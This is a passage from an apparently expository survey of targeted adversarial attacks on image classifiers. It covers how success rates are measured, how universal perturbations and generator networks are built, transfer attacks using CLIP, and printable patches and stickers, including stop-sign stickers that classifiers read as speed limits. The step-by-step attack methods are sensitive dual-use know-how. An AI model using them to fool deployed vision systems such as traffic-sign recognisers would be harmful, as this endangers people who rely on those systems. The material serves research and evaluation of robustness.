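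Jiang and colleagues combined 20 subjects with 30 target classes, which gave 600 pairs for each setting, and attacked the network ResNet-50. To separate the attack from the mere presence of the carrier, they also generated each picture with the carrier but without the attack (the clean image) and calculated a conditional rate:

conditional top-5 success = (images with the target outside the top five when clean and inside it after the attack) / (images with the target outside the top five when clean)

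The top five labels are used because some subjects have no exact ImageNet class, so the first label alone describes the picture poorly. The table covers three ways of building the attack into the picture.

| Method | Carrier | Eligible, of 600 | Raw top-1 | Raw top-5 | Conditional top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paste subject onto background, then attack | Non-target | 589 | 96.50% | 99.50% | 99.49% |
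| Paste subject onto background, then attack | Target | 450 | 98.00% | 99.67% | 99.56% |
| Repaint background, then attack | Non-target | 593 | 95.00% | 98.50% | 98.48% |
| Repaint background, then attack | Target | 322 | 99.67% | 99.83% | 99.69% |
| Attack while repainting | Non-target | 594 | 29.67% | 55.83% | 55.39% |
| Attack while repainting | Target | 320 | 74.17% | 90.67% | 82.50% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the conditional rates stay close to the raw ones, which is true of every row except the last, where the rate falls by eight points. The raw rate in that row counts 544 of 600 images as successes, but 280 of the 600 already had the target class in the top five before the attack. Of the other 320, the attack succeeded on 264.

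Even the conditional rates aren't fully comparable between carriers, because the 82.50% comes from 320 pairs in which ResNet-50 overlooked the target carrier, while the 55.39% comes from 594 pairs of all kinds. A fairer comparison would use only pairs eligible under both carriers.

The main results on other classifiers have no such correction. With the background repainted first, the average top-five rate on those models rises from 3.00% with a non-target carrier to 52.13% with a target carrier. ResNet-50 already ranked the target in the top five for almost half of these clean images, so some of the 52.13% probably comes from ordinary recognition of an object in the image.

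### How the choice of target changes the score

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases: the target is a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach, or the hardest. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method succeeded on 51% of images for random targets, 99% for the easiest and 1% for the hardest. Repeated small steps succeeded on 100% of images in all three cases. Even when an attack always succeeds, the choice of target affects the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner's own attack produced changes with an average Euclidean length of 0.17 for the easiest target, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest.

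The runner-up, the class with the second-highest score on the original image, is usually an easy target. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) found that untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes often changed the prediction to the runner-up. This happened 41.10% of the time with the one-step method and 65.79% of the time with DeepFool, which looks for a nearby decision boundary. A success rate for runner-up targets is therefore closer to an untargeted success rate than the label "targeted" suggests.

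Many evaluators choose the least likely class instead. Wiyatno and colleagues explain that this rules out successes in which the classifier confuses two very similar classes, which is easy to cause and fairly harmless. A strong attack can succeed almost as often on the least likely class as on the second most likely. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, the attack reached the second most likely class on all 100 images, with an average of 1.02 queries to the victim model, and the least likely class on 97, with an average of 2.20. Three failures are too few to show a reliable difference in success, but the extra queries suggest that the least likely class was harder to reach.

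Random targets represent the whole range of classes better, but they add noise to the results. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes that it is easier to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog than for an airplane, and found that random selection made its transfer results vary considerably. Researchers who compare two attacks can reduce this variation by giving both the same target for each image.

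Trying every wrong class as the target avoids depending on which one is picked, but evaluators still need a rule for combining the results. Suppose an attack on one image reaches 300 of the 999 wrong classes. The attack counts as a success if reaching any wrong class is enough, and as a failure if it must reach all of them. Averaged over the classes, its success rate is 30%. With 1,000 classes, evaluators usually try only a few, and may miss one that the attack could reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed with its nine targets, but an attack succeeded on the class ranked 18th for one image and 52nd for the other.

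Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish success rates at three levels of detail. The rate for a source-target pair covers only images of one class that the attacker wants classified as another, such as cats as owls. The rate for a target covers all eligible images, whatever they show. The overall rate is an average that weights all targets equally, so that common classes don't dominate. The table gives the study's figures for 90% success, converted from mean squared errors to root-mean-square changes in pixel values on the 0-to-255 scale.

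| Images | Resolution | Untargeted | Average over targets | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds, 15 classes | 64 × 64 | 6.6 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Vegetable seeds, 15 classes | 400 × 400 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Food, 30 classes | 64 × 64 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Food, 30 classes | 400 × 400 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| AI-generated images, 10 classes | 64 × 64 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| AI-generated images, 10 classes | 400 × 400 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

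At each of the four resolutions in the study, the hardest target needed a perturbation 16% to 37% larger than the average over targets. That difference is modest, but these tasks had at most 30 classes. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's least likely targets needed perturbations with more than twice the Euclidean length of those for random targets.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested every source-target pair and report that no pair was practically impossible to attack, but they don't give success rates for individual pairs. Those rates would be imprecise. The vegetable set has 300 images per class and a tenth are for testing, so each pair has only about 30 test images. A result of 27 successes out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

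### What to report beside the rate

A success rate needs to be reported with the attack's budget, which is the maximum size of the perturbation in a stated norm and pixel scale. For a patch, the budget is its area, and a square patch covering 5% of a 224-by-224 image is about 50 pixels on each side. The patch's position also matters, because an attacker who tries many positions and keeps the best one has more chances to succeed.

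The same goes for random restarts and repeated samples. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues drew ten samples for each case, kept the best one, and reported a success rate of 97.82%. The closest earlier method also got ten samples per case and reached 59.23%, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But a reader who saw only the 97.82% could easily mistake it for the success rate of a single sample.

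The number of steps is also an incomplete measure of effort, because some steps need more computation than others. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts every forward and backward pass through the network. By that count, AutoAttack under the L∞ norm used from 192 passes on one classifier to 6,691 on another. Results also depend on the software used to run the attack. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all tested attacks across budgets. One version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26% with another's. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Tests of a defence must also state whether the attacker knew about it.

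Visibility should be measured separately, on the same images as the success rate. When Zhang and colleagues chose the samples with the highest target probability, top-five success on one other model rose from 3.85% to 11.54%, but similarity to the original fell from 0.97 to 0.88 in their user study. Jiang and colleagues compared several attacks that all reached 100% success on ResNet-50, which makes the damage easier to judge. On an automatic similarity score with a maximum of 1, the subject scored 0.79 without a carrier and 0.93 or 0.98 with a target carrier, depending on the method.

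Jiang and colleagues also asked people to pick the main subject of each picture from four labels, and the majority chose the intended subject for 5,398 of 5,400 images. This shows that the carrier stayed in the background, but people may still have noticed it. With a target carrier, "ambulance" correctly describes part of the picture.

The last item is the uncertainty in the success rate. For a rate p on n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 600 successes out of 960 in the example, that is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 59% to 66%. The formula can greatly understate the uncertainty when the images share a few targets. Suppose a study uses 30 random targets with 20 images each, and the attack always works for half of all possible targets and never for the rest. The formula gives a standard error of 2 points for the 600 images, but the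 correct figure is about 9 points because the result depends on which 30 targets were drawn. Studies should therefore state the number of targets as well as the number of images, and calculate the uncertainty across both.

### Success as a curve

Researchers can measure success across a range of budgets by finding the smallest change that produces the target class for each image. Suppose these changes are 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 levels for five images. The success rate is then 40% at a budget of 4 levels, 60% at 8 and 100% at 16. Plotting the rate against the budget gives a curve. Reporting only the 60% rate would omit how quickly success rises at smaller and larger budgets.

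Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the perturbation budget. If attack A succeeds on 60% of images at a budget of 8 levels and 65% at 16, while attack B succeeds on 40% and 95%, A is better at the smaller budget and B at the larger. Scionis and colleagues found many such reversals among defended classifiers, although they measured robust accuracy, not targeted success. As the budget varied, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five ranks under the Euclidean norm, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two under L∞. Rankings also changed greatly with the norm. The CIFAR-10 classifier that ranked first under L∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms they tested.

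Curves don't always cross. In the targeted tests of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the curves for different target classes had much the same shape, though some were shifted toward larger changes, and resolution had an effect along each whole curve. Their figures for 90% success therefore summarize the trend reasonably well, though we need the curves to know this.

Plotting success rate against the perturbation budget also helps expose a faulty attack. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the best possible success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. With no limit, it should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the image with one that the classifier already assigns to the target class. A measured curve that dips or levels off below 100% shows that the search is missing perturbations that would work.

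The measured curve is always a lower bound, because a better search may find a smaller change. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation when they compare defences. If a new classifier has lower robust accuracy at every budget after a short test than an established one has after a long test, they can reject it without further testing, because more searching cannot improve its result.

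## How can one perturbation push many images to the same class?

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image, which takes many passes through the network each time. An attacker computes a universal perturbation once, from a set of sample images, and can then add it to any other image without running the classifier again or looking at the image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for untargeted attacks. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through the sample images one at a time. If the pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that moves the image across a decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and shrinks the pattern to fit the budget if necessary. It makes several passes through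 the images, until the pattern changes the labels of enough of them.

With 10,000 sample images and a limit of 10 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, the pattern changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. These rates count every change of label, even from a wrong label to the right one, so they differ slightly from the error rate under attack. Fewer samples gave weaker patterns. On GoogLeNet, the rate was a little over 30% with 500 images, compared with 78.9% with 10,000.

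That weakness came mostly from the algorithm. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), the 2016 method reached 48.7% on AlexNet with 500 images, while the newer method reached 96.1% with 500 images and 97.2% with the full sample.

For each class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also recorded the label that most of its images received after the attack. For most classes, it was one of a few dominant labels. An untargeted universal pattern therefore already sends many images to the same few classes, but the attacker doesn't choose them. The researchers suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

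### Aiming the pattern at one class

A targeted attacker looks for the pattern v that sends the largest share of images to the target class t:

maximise the share of images x with label(x + v) = t, with |v(i)| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

As with a single image, the labels give no useful gradient. The attacker can build the pattern from steps computed for single images or minimise a loss averaged over many images.

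Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, used single images. Their algorithm adapts the 2016 one:

1. Start with a blank pattern.
2. Take the next image in random order and add the current pattern. If the classifier reports the target class, go on to another image.
3. If it doesn't, compute one gradient step toward the target, starting from the image with the pattern already on it.
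4. Run the classifier again. If the step did not produce the target class, discard it.
5. If it did, add the step to the pattern and shrink the pattern back to the budget.
6. After the last image, measure the share of all sample images that the pattern sends to the target. Start another pass unless the share is 100% or the passes have run out (five for ImageNet, ten for CIFAR-10).

The check in step 4 is new. It is needed because one gradient step may fall short of the target, whereas DeepFool continues until it crosses a boundary. The algorithm discards steps that fall short, so an image far from the target contributes nothing until the pattern has brought it within one step. The pattern is therefore built first from the images that are easiest to move to the target. Shrinking the pattern in step 5 can undo earlier successes, so the algorithm has to recount them after each pass.

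Hirano and Takemoto limited the Euclidean length of the pattern to 6% or 8% of the length of an average image. On ImageNet, that is a root-mean-square change of about 8 or 10 levels per pixel value, though single values can change by more. They computed each pattern from 40,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. The table shows the targeted success rate on the test images, first at 6% and then at 8%.

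| Network | Golf ball | Broccoli | Stone wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.6%, 80.6% | 29.0%, 59.5% | 46.7%, 74.5% |
| VGG-19 | 55.2%, 80.1% | 30.5%, 59.4% | 48.1%, 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.5%, 89.8% | 46.6%, 73.9% | 74.4%, 91.3% |

The rates on the sample images were at most 1.2 points higher, so the patterns depended little on the particular images used to make them. Random patterns of the same length succeeded on less than 1% of images. Success varied a lot with the target class (broccoli was the hardest for every network), so three targets are too few for a reliable average across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

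A single perturbation for many images also has to be larger when the attacker chooses the class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' untargeted pattern for VGG-16 changed 90.3% of labels with a Euclidean length of 2,000. Hirano and Takemoto's targeted patterns for the same network had a length of 4,000 and produced the chosen class on 60% to 81% of images.

On CIFAR-10, their success rates exceeded 80% when the pattern was 5% as long as an average image, or about 7 levels per value. These rates include the test images that already belong to the target class, about a tenth of the total, so a raw rate of 80% corresponds to roughly 78% of the images from other classes. On ImageNet, this correction is negligible because only one image in a thousand shows the target.

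Most later methods minimise an average loss instead. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of images, adds the current pattern to all of them, and averages the gradients of the loss for the target class. Suppose brightening a certain pixel helps 40 images in a batch of 64 and hurts the other 24, by the same amount each. The average gradient then favours brightening it, but only a quarter as strongly as if it helped all 64. Over many batches, changes that help most images accumulate, while changes that help only a few mostly cancel out. Images far from the target class contribute from the first step, because the attacker doesn't discard unfinished attempts.

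### Training a network to produce the patterns

Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues (2017), in *UPSET and ANGRI*, trained a network to produce the patterns. UPSET's network R receives a target class and nothing else, and outputs one pattern for that class. The attacker multiplies the pattern by a scale factor s, adds it to an image, and clips the result to valid pixel values:

x′ = clip( x + s · R(t) )

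Training adjusts the weights of R to reduce the cross-entropy loss for the target class on x′, plus a penalty on the pattern's length:

−log p(t) + w · (length of R(t))²

The method sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. A larger w gives fainter patterns and a lower success rate. The attacker can target several classifiers at once by including a cross-entropy term for each. Training R by backpropagation requires the gradients of the classifiers in the loss, so the method is a white-box attack on those classifiers, although Sarkar and colleagues call it black-box.

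UPSET succeeded on 90% to 97% of images on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. ANGRI, a companion network that also receives the image and fits its pattern to it, succeeded on 94% to 98%. Using one pattern for all images is a bigger disadvantage than these rates suggest, because ANGRI's changes were also less visible. On handwritten digits, UPSET succeeded on only 56% to 73%, and 0 and 1 were difficult targets. When Sarkar and colleagues raised w, the network stopped producing patterns for those two digits. All ten targets share one loss, so training can reduce the total by producing no pattern for the targets that need the largest changes.

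After training, UPSET needs one addition per image, but so does any universal pattern. Its network for digits has about 1.6 million weights, based on the published layer sizes, yet it can produce only ten patterns of 784 values each. An attacker could optimise those 7,840 values directly. A generator makes more sense when it also receives the image, as ANGRI does, or when there are enough targets to benefit from shared weights.

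In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Hirano and Takemoto argue that generators require too much computation for large image sets such as ImageNet. They give no timings, and their 2019 version left the comparison to future work. Their argument is too strong, since the 2025 comparison of untargeted methods includes a generator, GAP, that worked on ImageNet. GAP reached 88.6% on AlexNet, against 84.3% for the 2016 algorithm.

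The time needed for direct optimisation grows with the number of targets. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) report that 100 steps with batches of 128 images took between 19 and 34 minutes on one graphics card, depending on the network. They used at least 200 steps per pattern. At the fastest rate, 200 steps would take about 38 minutes for one target and 26 days for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Direct optimisation is therefore the obvious choice for a handful of targets. None of these studies timed both methods on the same task, so it is unclear whether a generator would be faster for all 1,000.

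### Moving one class and leaving the others alone

A pattern that makes a classifier label every image as broccoli is easy to notice. Some attackers may prefer a pattern that affects only one source class, for example so that a classifier labels "turn right" signs as "turn left" but classifies all other signs correctly. Computing the pattern from images of the source class alone doesn't confine its effect to that class. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a pattern computed this way also sent images from other classes to the target, 74.5% of them on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10.

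They therefore fill half of each batch with images from the source class and half with images from other classes, and minimise a combined loss:

loss = (loss for moving the source class) + α · (loss for keeping the other classes)

The first part lowers the logit of the original class and raises the target's logit until it leads by a set margin. Once an image reaches that margin, it no longer contributes to raising the target's logit, so images already in the target class don't dominate the pattern. The second part is the cross-entropy loss on the other images, using the label each had before the attack.

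On ImageNet, with α = 1 and a budget of 15 levels, networks classified about 75% of source-class images as the target class, averaged over ten pairs of classes and four networks. They also classified 16% of images from other classes as the target. The gap between source-class images and others was largest for traffic signs. In one pairing, networks classified every sign of the source class as the target but under 2% of other signs, perhaps because signs of one type look so alike. On satellite photographs and household objects, the rates were above 94% for the source class and around 30% for the rest.

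The ImageNet pattern that Benz and colleagues present as selective clearly does distinguish between classes, but the source class is only one of a thousand. If an attacker added such a pattern to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the target class would gain about 38 images from the source class and about 8,000 from other classes, which anyone monitoring the classifier's output would notice. The 16% leaves out images that the pattern pushes into other wrong classes, so the total disturbance may be larger.

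The weight α controls this trade-off. The table gives the share of images that Benz and colleagues' patterns made the classifier assign to the target class, with ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10.

| α | ImageNet, source class | ImageNet, other classes | CIFAR-10, source class | CIFAR-10, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 60.6% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 31.5% | 90.1% | 37.8% |
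| 1 | 94.0% | 21.4% | 84.6% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 70.8% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 5.1% |

On ImageNet, α = 2 looks like a better choice than the α = 1 of the main experiments. It more than halves the effect on other classes and lowers the success rate on the source class by four points, which is only two images in a class with 50 test images. Benz and colleagues also used a single pattern to move three source classes to one target. On VGG-16, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, the pattern moved 67% to 70% of the source images to the target, along with 26% to 29% of the images from other classes.

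Akhtar and colleagues' label-universal attack has the same aim. It first runs for 100 steps on images from the source class alone, then adds images from other classes, with a gradient that raises the classifier's confidence in their correct labels. A scaling factor gives the two gradients similar weight. At 15 levels, the attack moved on average 71% to 86% of source images on four ImageNet networks and 24% to 37% of images from other classes. Both ranges are mostly higher than Benz and colleagues' averages, but the studies used different pairs of classes, so it is hard to tell which method separates the classes better.

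When the perturbation's size is not limited, the same attack gives a rough measure of how far one class is from another. Moving images into a class can take a much smaller perturbation than moving them out of it. On MobileNet-V2, Akhtar and colleagues needed a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 7,450 to get 95% of school bus images classified as space shuttles, but only 4,680 for the reverse.

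### One pattern, many different targets

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) used one pattern to send each image to its own chosen class, such as a cat to "tree", a tortoise to "plane" and a house to "dinosaur". He found the pattern by ordinary gradient descent on the average cross-entropy loss, with a separate target for every image. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 224-by-224 inputs, 200 steps were enough to move every image to its randomly chosen class in batches of up to about 160 images. In larger batches, more images reached their targets in total, but some did not, probably because the optimisation favoured the easier ones.

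A multi-attack would be impossible if the logits were weighted sums of the pixels. One pattern would shift the logits of every image by the same amounts, so a shift that favours "tree" for the cat would favour it just as much for the house. The attack works only because the network responds differently to the same pattern on different images. It is fitted to a fixed list of images, so it isn't universal in the sense of working on new ones.

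One perturbation can change the predictions for more images when their resolution is higher, and the number of successes seemed to grow with the logarithm of the image's width. Larger perturbations also increase the number, and Fort's were well above the usual 8/255 even at the highest resolution. Averaging the logits of up to ten small, independently trained CIFAR-10 classifiers reduced it. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on real labels. Using random noise instead of photographs made no visible difference.

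Fort also offers a simple formula for the maximum. Suppose that N regions, each with a confident label, surround every image, and that the labels around one image are unrelated to those around another. With C classes, a given change has a 1/C chance of reaching the right class for one image and a (1/C)ⁿ chance for n images. Some region should work for all of them as long as N · (1/C)ⁿ is at least 1, so:

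maximum n ≈ log(N) / log(C)

Fort uses the formula in reverse to estimate N from the measured n. For 100 images and 1,000 classes, it gives 10³⁰⁰ regions around each image. The estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the surroundings of different images are unrelated, which universal perturbations contradict. Under that assumption, sending 100 images to "hen" would be as hard as sending them to 100 random classes. In practice a shared target is far easier, since Hirano and Takemoto's patterns moved thousands of new images to one class. The formula may still fairly describe how quickly unrelated targets use up the available freedom, but 10³⁰⁰ shouldn't be read as a count of regions.

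Fort also made the label depend on the strength of the pattern. Adding one pattern to an airplane picture one, two, three, four or five times produced a different chosen class each time. Fort optimised another pattern to give "nematode" at every strength from 1 to 60, and it still did so at about 160.

### Transformers and CLIP

The networks in most of these experiments are convolutional. Recent work has turned to vision transformers and to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar if the text describes the image. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with the embedding of each class name and reports the closest. An attacker can therefore specify a target in words and look for the pattern that brings images closest to it:

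maximise the average similarity between embedding(x + v) and embedding(target text)

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, use this objective for targeted patterns. For untargeted patterns, they use a similar one that pushes each image's embedding away from its original position. From a pool of up to 64 CLIP models, their method selects a few at each step that the current pattern doesn't yet fool well. With a pool of 16, using one model per step was about as successful as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8.0.

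Their main results are untargeted. At 12/255, a single pattern removed an average of 63.4% of the ImageNet accuracy of nine CLIP models outside the pool, compared with 31.2% for a pattern computed on one model. These figures show that CLIP-style classifiers are vulnerable to universal patterns, but not how often an attacker could get a chosen label.

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured targeted success on ordinary classifiers instead of CLIP models. Their attack, UnivIntruder, computes one pattern per target on a single CLIP model, using the list of class names and images from outside the victim's training data. It favors patterns that shift an image's embedding in the direction from the image's own label toward the target's name, and away from the names of the other classes. At every step it also randomly rotates, moves, rescales and partly covers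 the images. Without these transformations, success on ResNets trained on ImageNet fell from 77.6% to 2.4%, and without the other class names it fell to 20.4%.

With "hen" as the target, the pattern succeeded on 69.7% of ImageNet images, averaged over seven families of networks that were not used to compute it. The success rate was 65.8% to 85.1% for the five convolutional families, 63.4% for the vision transformer ViT, and 40.8% for Swin, a transformer that processes the image in small windows. But Swin ranked "hen" among its top five classes for 99.7% of images, and many of its misses may have been predictions of similar birds, such as partridges.

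An attacker with access to a transformer's gradients should do at least as well, since they could start from the same pattern. But the budget was 32/255, twice the usual limit for attacks that transfer between models. Ten volunteers mostly noticed the changes at that strength, although they called only 32.7% of the images abnormal. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget to 16/255 lowered success from 96.3% to 71.1%. The choice of target made little difference on that dataset, where average success ranged from 90% to 98% across five target classes at the full budget. "Hen" was the only target tested for the ImageNet figure, and Hirano and Takemoto's gap between golf balls and broccoli suggests that other targets could give quite different results.

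## How do patches, stickers and translucent overlays work?

A universal perturbation changes every pixel of an image slightly. Patches, stickers and overlays make larger changes that people can usually see, and an attacker can print many of them and put them in front of a camera. One formula covers them all:

new image = (1 − a·m) · x + a·m · p

Here x is the original image, p is the attacker's pattern, and a is its opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). The mask m is 1 where the pattern lies, 0 elsewhere, and in between at any soft edges. The table applies the formula to one pixel with an original value of 0.8 and a pattern value of 0.1. In the sticker example, the light is half as bright, which halves both values.

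| Case | a | m | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, pixel underneath it | 1 | 1 | 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Patch, pixel beside it | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Sticker on an object in shade | 1 | 1 | 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Overlay on the whole image | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.59 |

A patch hides whatever is underneath it, while a translucent overlay keeps the picture but lowers its contrast. At an opacity of 0.3, a difference of 0.5 between two neighbouring pixels shrinks to 0.35. The effect also depends on the original pixel. A pattern value of 0.1 darkens a bright pixel of 0.8 by 0.21 but brightens a black one by 0.03, whereas additive noise would shift both by the same amount. Even at this fairly faint opacity, an overlay can change a pixel value by up to 76 levels, far more than the usual noise budgets allow, including the 16 levels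 common for transfer attacks.

The attacker computes p by gradient descent, as with other perturbations. The gradient for each value of p is the gradient for the blended pixel multiplied by a·m, which is zero outside the mask, so values there never change.

### Averaging over angles, sizes and light

A pattern fitted to one picture can stop working when it moves a few pixels, turns or falls into shadow. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of conditions and minimises the average loss across it:

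minimise the average, over random transformations T, of loss( T(x′), t )

Each T is one random combination of position, size, angle and lighting. For a patch that has to work in any scene, the attacker transforms the patch, blends it into a random image, and averages over images as well. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws a batch of random transformations.
2. The attacker applies them to the current pattern and runs the classifier on each result.
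3. Backpropagation carries the average loss for the target class back through the transformations to the pattern.
4. The attacker adjusts the pattern, returns any invalid colours to the valid range, and draws a new batch.

Step 3 is easy for rotation and resizing, because each pixel of the result is a weighted sum of pixels in the original pattern. The averaging works as it does for universal perturbations, but over views instead of images. Black and white stripes one pixel wide swap colors when the pattern shifts by a pixel, so the averaging will probably cancel them out.

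Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, using Inception v3. The transformations rotated each image by up to 22.5 degrees, scaled it by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, moved it, changed its brightness and added noise. Inception v3 classified 70.0% of the transformed originals correctly. It classified 96.4% of the attacked images as the target class and 0.9% as the correct class.

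Making a perturbation robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires making it larger, and its robustness is not guaranteed under conditions outside the chosen range. If the range is too wide, the attack becomes impossible. For example, no pattern could work under a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

### The toaster patch

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made a patch that causes classifiers to predict a chosen class in almost any scene. They trained it by pasting it onto random ImageNet photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting it to raise the average log-probability of that class. They didn't limit its colours, because many classifiers run without a person checking each input, and people who do notice the patch may take it for art.

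In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a convolutional network, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker next to the banana, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker didn't cover the banana or look much like a toaster.

A single photograph doesn't give a success rate, so they also inserted patches digitally into test images. They compared four kinds:

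- a patch trained and tested on one network
- a patch trained on five networks together and tested on the same five
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on a fifth
- an ordinary picture of a toaster, as a control

Patches of each size were placed at random positions on 400 random photographs, which keeps the standard error of each success rate below 2.5 percentage points. Larger patches succeeded more often, and the trained patches were far more effective than an ordinary picture of a toaster, the target class.

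Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested the method of Brown and colleagues with "toaster" as the target and a large patch of 84 by 84 pixels, which covers 14% of a 224-by-224 image. The attack succeeded on 97.9% to 100% of images, depending on the network.

Brown and colleagues also disguised the patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern and cutting it into the shape of a peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. The printed version was weaker against a classifier they hadn't used to train it. A commercial phone app reported the target class only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. They hadn't adjusted the colours for printing, which may explain some of the loss. They also advise keeping a printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

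### Smaller patches that exist only as files

An attacker who can edit the image file doesn't need a patch that survives printing or movement. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg's *LaVAN* (2018) explored this case with 42-by-42-pixel squares on 299-by-299-pixel images, covering about 2% of each image. *LaVAN* fitted each square to one image, one target class and one position. Each round of fitting used two gradients, one for the target's score and one for the score of the class currently ranked first. Fitting stopped when the target reached the desired confidence, usually 90%, or after 10,000 rounds.

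The target reached that confidence in 79% of roughly 100 random combinations and ranked first in 91%. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on a defence against patches, notes that the squares usually lay away from the main object. The attack therefore didn't depend on hiding the object.

These rates are high for such a small area, but the squares had an advantage that no printed patch can have. Their pixel values could go beyond the valid range, so a square could be brighter than white in the network's input. The toaster patch needs more area than the LaVAN squares because it has to work on unknown scenes, at any position, and in colours that can be printed.

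### Turtles and road signs

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps. The attacker computes a pattern and manufactures it, a camera captures it, and the classifier processes the picture. Printing and photography both distort the pattern, so it has to be much stronger than noise added directly to an image file.

Athalye and colleagues applied expectation over transformation to the surface colours of three-dimensional objects. For a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can compute gradients for those colours. In simulation, they paired each of ten objects with 20 random target classes and rendered each resulting object in 100 random poses. The average targeted success rate was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, and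 a few objects were rarely classified as their target.

They then printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, in colour. To account for printing and photography, they added random colour errors, camera noise and brightness changes between half and double to the training conditions. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle", its target class, in 82% of photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and was right in 2%. For the baseball, whose target was "espresso", the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier always labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

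Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. The pattern moved the picture toward a group of related classes more reliably than it produced the exact target. The evidence is strong for these two objects, but two are too few to estimate how well the method works for printed objects in general.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road-sign classifiers. They worried that simulated transformations would miss some physical effects, so they also trained the pattern on real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles. They kept the pattern within the sign's edges because an attacker can't control what is behind the sign.

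To decide where to put stickers on a sign, researchers first computed a pattern for the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered in the regions where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then placed a mask shaped to look like graffiti over those regions and computed the final pattern inside it.

A further penalty discouraged colours that the printer couldn't produce. For each colour in the pattern, the penalty multiplied its distances from all printable colours together. The product is zero if the colour is printable, because one of the distances is then zero.

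The tests used two road-sign classifiers. The first classified 17 common US signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. The second classified German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. Other tests used stickers on household objects to attack Inception v3. The table includes only targeted successes.

| Object and change | Classifier | Target | Fixed positions | Frames from a moving car |
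|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign, stickers shaped like graffiti | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
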